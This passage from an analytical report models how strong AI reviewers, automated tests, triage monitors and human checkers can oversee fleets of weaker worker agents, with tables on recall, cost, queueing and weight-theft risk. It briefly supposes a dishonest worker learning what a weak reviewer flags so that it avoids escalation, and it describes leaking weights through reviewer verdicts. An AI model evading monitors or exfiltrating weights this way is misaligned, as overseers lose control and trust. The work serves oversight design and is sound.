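defective share of accepted work = (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)/*a*

The table applies them to workers that get 60% of their submissions right, and assumes that a review costs a tenth of what it would cost to have the strong model do the task. The strict reviewer has about the same rates as GPT-5.6 Sol had on planted bugs in the astrophysics toolkit. The lenient reviewer is slightly better than GPT-5.6 Terra was in a single reading of scientific code.

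| | Lenient reviewer | Strict reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 70% | 98% |
| False alarm rate | 20% | 58% |
| Share of submissions accepted | 60% | 26% |
| Reviews per accepted result | 1.67 | 3.85 |
| Strong-model cost per accepted result | 0.17*G* | 0.38*G* |
| Saving in strong-model cost | 83% | 62% |
| Defective share of accepted work | 20% | 3% |

The strict reviewer needs more than twice as much reviewing per result as the lenient one, but it still saves most of the strong model's time. For every 100 accepted results, it does 218 more reviews and lets through about 17 fewer defects, so avoiding each defect takes an extra 1.3*G* of reviewing. A developer should prefer the strict reviewer if a missed defect would waste more than that, which could easily happen if later experiments relied on the result.

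Reviewing saves strong-model time only if *v*/*G* is less than *a*. With the lenient reviewer, a review must take less than 60% of the time the strong model would need to do the task, and with the strict one, less than 26%. A strict reviewer is therefore a poor choice for small tasks, because reviewing them takes a larger share of that time.

Each rejection also adds to the workers' costs. In the earlier example of a medium-sized experiment, the strong model could do the work for $40, while each attempt by a weaker model cost $10 and each review $2.50. An accepted result would cost $21 with the lenient reviewer and $48 with the strict one. The strict reviewer would therefore make the work more expensive than using the strong model alone, although less than $10 of the $48 would be for the strong model. A developer worried about theft might accept the extra cost to keep its best model in the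 enclave.

### What happens when workers keep trying

The formulas assume that attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of success. Helpful comments from the reviewer would make the next attempt more likely to succeed. But some tasks are too hard for the worker, and those keep returning to the reviewer until it accepts a wrong answer.

If workers succeed 90% of the time on half of the tasks and 30% on the other half, they still get 60% right overall. If they resubmit until the lenient reviewer accepts, the accepted work is defective on 4% of the easy tasks and 47% of the hard ones, which makes 25% overall instead of 20%. Allowing only two attempts reduces this to 22%, but the developer then has to abandon 18% of the tasks or give them to the strong model.

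The comparison with *G* also leaves out the strong model's own errors. If the strong model got a fifth of the tasks wrong and nobody reviewed its work, its output would have the same error rate as the work the lenient reviewer accepts. Each correct result would then cost 1.25*G*, so the formulas understate what reviewing saves.

### From review time to workers per reviewer

The number of workers that one reviewer can serve is

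workers per reviewer = (working time ÷ review time) × share of time the reviewer may be busy

If each worker does four hours of work between reviews and each review takes 12 minutes, a reviewer working full time can serve 20 workers. If the reviewer can be busy only 80% of the time, it can serve 16.

This assumes a revision takes as long as the original work, but most revisions are probably quicker, so rejected work comes back sooner. If a revision takes one hour, the average time between submissions falls to 2.8 hours with the lenient reviewer and less than 1.8 hours with the strict one. The lenient reviewer can then serve 11 workers and the strict one 7.

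A reviewer needs some spare time because submissions arrive irregularly. If three arrive together, two have to wait, and the reviewer can't make up for the time it spent idle before they came. The busier the reviewer is, the fewer gaps it has in which to clear a backlog. For a single reviewer, the standard queueing formula is

average wait = review time × *u*/(1 − *u*)

where *u* is the share of time the reviewer is busy. The formula assumes that submissions arrive at random, that review times vary widely around their average, and that workers start something else while they wait. The table uses a 12-minute review and four hours of work.

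| Reviewer busy | Workers per reviewer | Average wait, one reviewer | Average wait, ten reviewers sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 12 minutes | under 1 minute |
| 80% | 16 | 48 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| 90% | 18 | 1 hour 48 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 95% | 19 | 3 hours 48 minutes | 20 minutes |

Going from 16 workers to 19 adds three hours to the average wait for a verdict. If the 16 workers instead stop working until they get a verdict, the average wait is only about 19 minutes. The wait is shorter because a waiting worker submits nothing new, but the workers lose that time.

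Sharing a queue helps because a submission can go to whichever reviewer is free first. A large developer could therefore keep its reviewers busy almost all the time, as long as submissions didn't arrive in bursts. But they may well arrive that way, for example when hundreds of training runs that started together finish together.

### Reviewing 30,000 agents

Mint reported roughly 30,000 agents at Anthropic. Anthropic hasn't said how often an agent finishes a piece of work. If each agent submitted work every two hours and a review took ten minutes, there would be 15,000 submissions an hour. That would keep 2,500 reviewers busy all the time, or 3,125 busy 80% of the time.

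A "few" strong reviewers may therefore mean thousands of sessions, but one copy of the weights may be able to serve many sessions. If each copy could serve 50, the developer would need 50 copies for 2,500 reviewers, compared with 600 to run all 30,000 agents on the strong model. If, as assumed earlier, each copy has a 1% risk of theft per year, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be about 40% with 50 copies and almost certain with 600.

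This many reviews would also weaken the enclave's limit on outgoing data. The 30,000 agents would need 360,000 reviews a day, which would produce 720 megabytes of text if each verdict is as long as in the earlier example. At that rate, a thief could send out a terabyte of weights in less than four years instead of more than a century. If the thief could shrink the weights to a tenth of their size, it would take about four and a half months. Shorter verdicts would help, but they would give the worker less information about what to fix.

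The number of workers may grow quickly too. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that the value of the company's internal Claude use, at customer prices, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. Some of that rise may come from a switch to more expensive models. Unless each reviewer can serve more workers, ten times as many workers will need ten times as many reviewers.

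### Ways to review less

A developer can reduce the load by reviewing a random sample of submissions, or by having weaker reviewers or automatic tests check the work first. The table uses invented rates to compare these options for the lenient reviewer and workers that get 60% right. The weak reviewer has 60% recall and a 20% false alarm rate, and the tests stop half of the defects with no false alarms. If either has already sent work back to the worker, the remaining errors are harder, and the strong reviewer's recall on them falls to 50%.

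| Arrangement | Strong reviews per accepted result | Worker attempts per accepted result | Defective share of accepted work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model reviews everything | 1.67 | 1.67 | 20% |
| Strong model reviews a random half | 0.63 | 1.25 | 33% |
| Weak reviewer passes only suspicious work to the strong model | 0.45 | 1.24 | 29% |
| Weak reviewer rejects suspicious work, strong model reviews the rest | 1.38 | 2.16 | 17% |
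| Tests first, strong model reviews what passes | 1.38 | 1.72 | 17% |
| Tests only | 0 | 1.25 | 25% |

Good tests are the best place to start. In this example, tests alone leave fewer defective submissions than a strong model that reviews half of the work, and they use none of the model's time on individual submissions. A strong reviewer may also find little that the tests missed, as in Dong's study of short programs. A developer would therefore have to measure the reviewer's recall on work that has passed the tests before deciding whether a full review is worthwhile.

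Reviewing only a sample of submissions removes few defects. If the strong model reviews one submission in ten, 39% of the accepted work is defective, hardly better than with no review. But a sample can measure how often each worker fails and reveal mistakes that a worker keeps making. If the same bug appears in 50 of 1,000 submissions, reviewing 10% of all submissions with 70% recall gives a 97% chance of finding it at least once. The same review has a 93% chance of missing a serious error that occurs in only one submission.

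Random sampling is at least hard for a worker to predict. If a weak reviewer chooses what the strong model checks, a dishonest worker might learn what that reviewer finds suspicious and avoid it, so the strong model would never see the submission.

### Reviewing only at the end

Reviewing finished work takes much less of the strong model's time than checking along the way. One reviewer could serve 16 workers if it spent 12 minutes reviewing each four-hour task at the end, but only 4 if it spent 12 minutes reviewing after every hour.

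*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) compares checking a coding agent's work at different points during a task. MiniMax-M2.7 attempted the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. At each checked step, it proposed up to five next actions, compared them and carried out the one it judged best. The experiment therefore didn't test a reviewer that accepts or rejects finished work.

| Steps checked | Share of steps | Tasks solved | Relative cost |
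|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Every step | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| Closing steps only | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |

The costs differ much more than the results do. Each checking method had only one run, and three runs without checking had a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, so the experiment can't show which method solved the most tasks. It suggests that checking every step adds a lot of cost for little benefit. The cost of checking only the closing steps excludes the cost of running the other model that identified them.

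Checking during the work can also disrupt it. When the researchers told MiniMax that a verifier would choose among its proposals and asked it for varied alternatives, it solved only about 70% of the tasks. It took fewer steps, and its work changed most early on, as it moved from exploring the code to fixing it.

Zou and colleagues also tested selection after the work was complete, by having MiniMax make three full attempts at each task and then choose one. The chosen attempt was correct on 75.9% of the tasks, while at least one of the three was correct on 82.2%. MiniMax was choosing among its own attempts, so a stronger reviewer might have picked a correct one more often.

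A worker that goes wrong early may waste days before a final review, as the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study did, so a long project probably needs one review of the plan and one of the finished work. If each review takes 12 minutes and the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, one reviewer could still serve 96 workers running two-day experiments.

### Letting a weaker reviewer decide what to escalate

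A cheap model can decide when an expensive one should check the work. Zou and colleagues trained a model with four billion weights to score each action a coding agent proposed. If the score was low, the agent generated alternatives and the small model chose among them. With MiniMax as the agent, the share of tasks solved rose from 75.5% to 77.2%. Checks were made on 3.4% of steps, and cost rose by 9%, excluding the small model's own computing. With DeepSeek V4 Flash as the agent, the share solved rose from 72.6% to 74.3%.

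In another test on 202 of the tasks, the small model decided when to check and the much larger MiniMax chose the action. This arrangement solved 73.3% of the tasks, compared with 72.0% when the small model did both. The gap is smaller than the variation between runs, so it is weak evidence for using a stronger model. In both arrangements, checks occurred at only 5% to 6% of steps.

Anthropic already uses a chain of this kind to watch its agents for dangerous behaviour. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that an automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions that Anthropic analysed from August. A separate system examines the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a person each week.

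The chain is evidence that triage can keep up with 30,000 agents. However, research mistakes are much more common than dangerous actions, so a chain that looked for them would have to escalate far more. In the table's example, the weak reviewer escalates 36% of submissions, which would reduce the number of busy reviewers from 2,500 to 900. The combined recall would be only 42%, because the weak reviewer has to flag a defect and the strong one has to confirm it (0.6 × 0.7).

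### The people at the end of the chain

People also have to read some of the results, if only to decide what the laboratory does next. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. In the company's research organisations, the ratio was 19 to one, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents.

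Agents also have to wait for humans. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that waiting for human input accounts for 80% of the delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that human code review has become the bottleneck there and relates this to Amdahl's law, under which the part of a process that doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole can get. If human review takes a fifth of a project's time, speeding up the AI's work can make the project at most five times as fast.

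Overloaded people may also review less carefully, which keeps the queue short but lets more errors through. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output using AI. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests.

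| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Pull requests reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests with written comments from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers therefore seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review and to have given the extra work only a quick approval. In the formula's terms, review time fell, and recall probably fell with it.

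Code quality didn't visibly collapse, as the company kept merging most pull requests and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects, and nobody knows what share of bugs the AI reviewers caught. The company gave its engineers unlimited AI tools, so results may differ elsewhere.

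AI developers' public code shows a similar decline in human review among some contributors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. People other than the author consistently reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so it may reflect a few very active people more than the use of AI itself. Among contributors the study calls "fleet operators", the rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI-written pull requests, and later fell below 30%.

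*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that human checking will limit the whole economy's gains from AI. In its model, more computing power and accumulated knowledge keep making tasks cheaper to automate, but the cost of verifying the results depends on human time and experience, so the gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check widens. Competition encourages companies to use unchecked work because they gain from the extra output while others bear part of the risk.

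Their argument directly challenges the enclave arrangement. They call using AI to check AI a "tempting shortcut" that creates false confidence when both systems have the same blind spots. The evidence on correlated errors supports that concern, but a reviewer that shares some of a worker's blind spots can still catch most of its errors, which reduces the work left for people. The danger is that people will treat the reviewer's approval as proof and stop checking.

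The number of people who can check may also shrink. Catalini and colleagues argue that experts learn to verify work by first doing the routine work that AI is taking over. At Anthropic, the junior share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, according to Financial Express. The effect on the supply of experts would take years to appear, and the paper predicts it from a model rather than measuring it.

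Human checking hasn't stopped research from accelerating so far. METR, an AI safety research organisation, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research and reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as finding no evidence of "significant bottlenecks" that would prevent further progress. METR measured speed by benchmark scores, so people could still be slow to review code, and many errors in individual experiments could still go unnoticed.

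People could still check a sample of what the strong reviewer accepts. The 30,000 agents in the earlier calculation would submit 360,000 pieces of work a day, and the lenient reviewer would accept 216,000 of them. If a person needed half an hour per piece, checking all the accepted work would take 13,500 people working eight hours a day, and checking a random 1% would take 135. About 430 of the 2,160 pieces in that sample would be defective, enough to show within a day or two which workers and which kinds of research the reviewer was judging badly.
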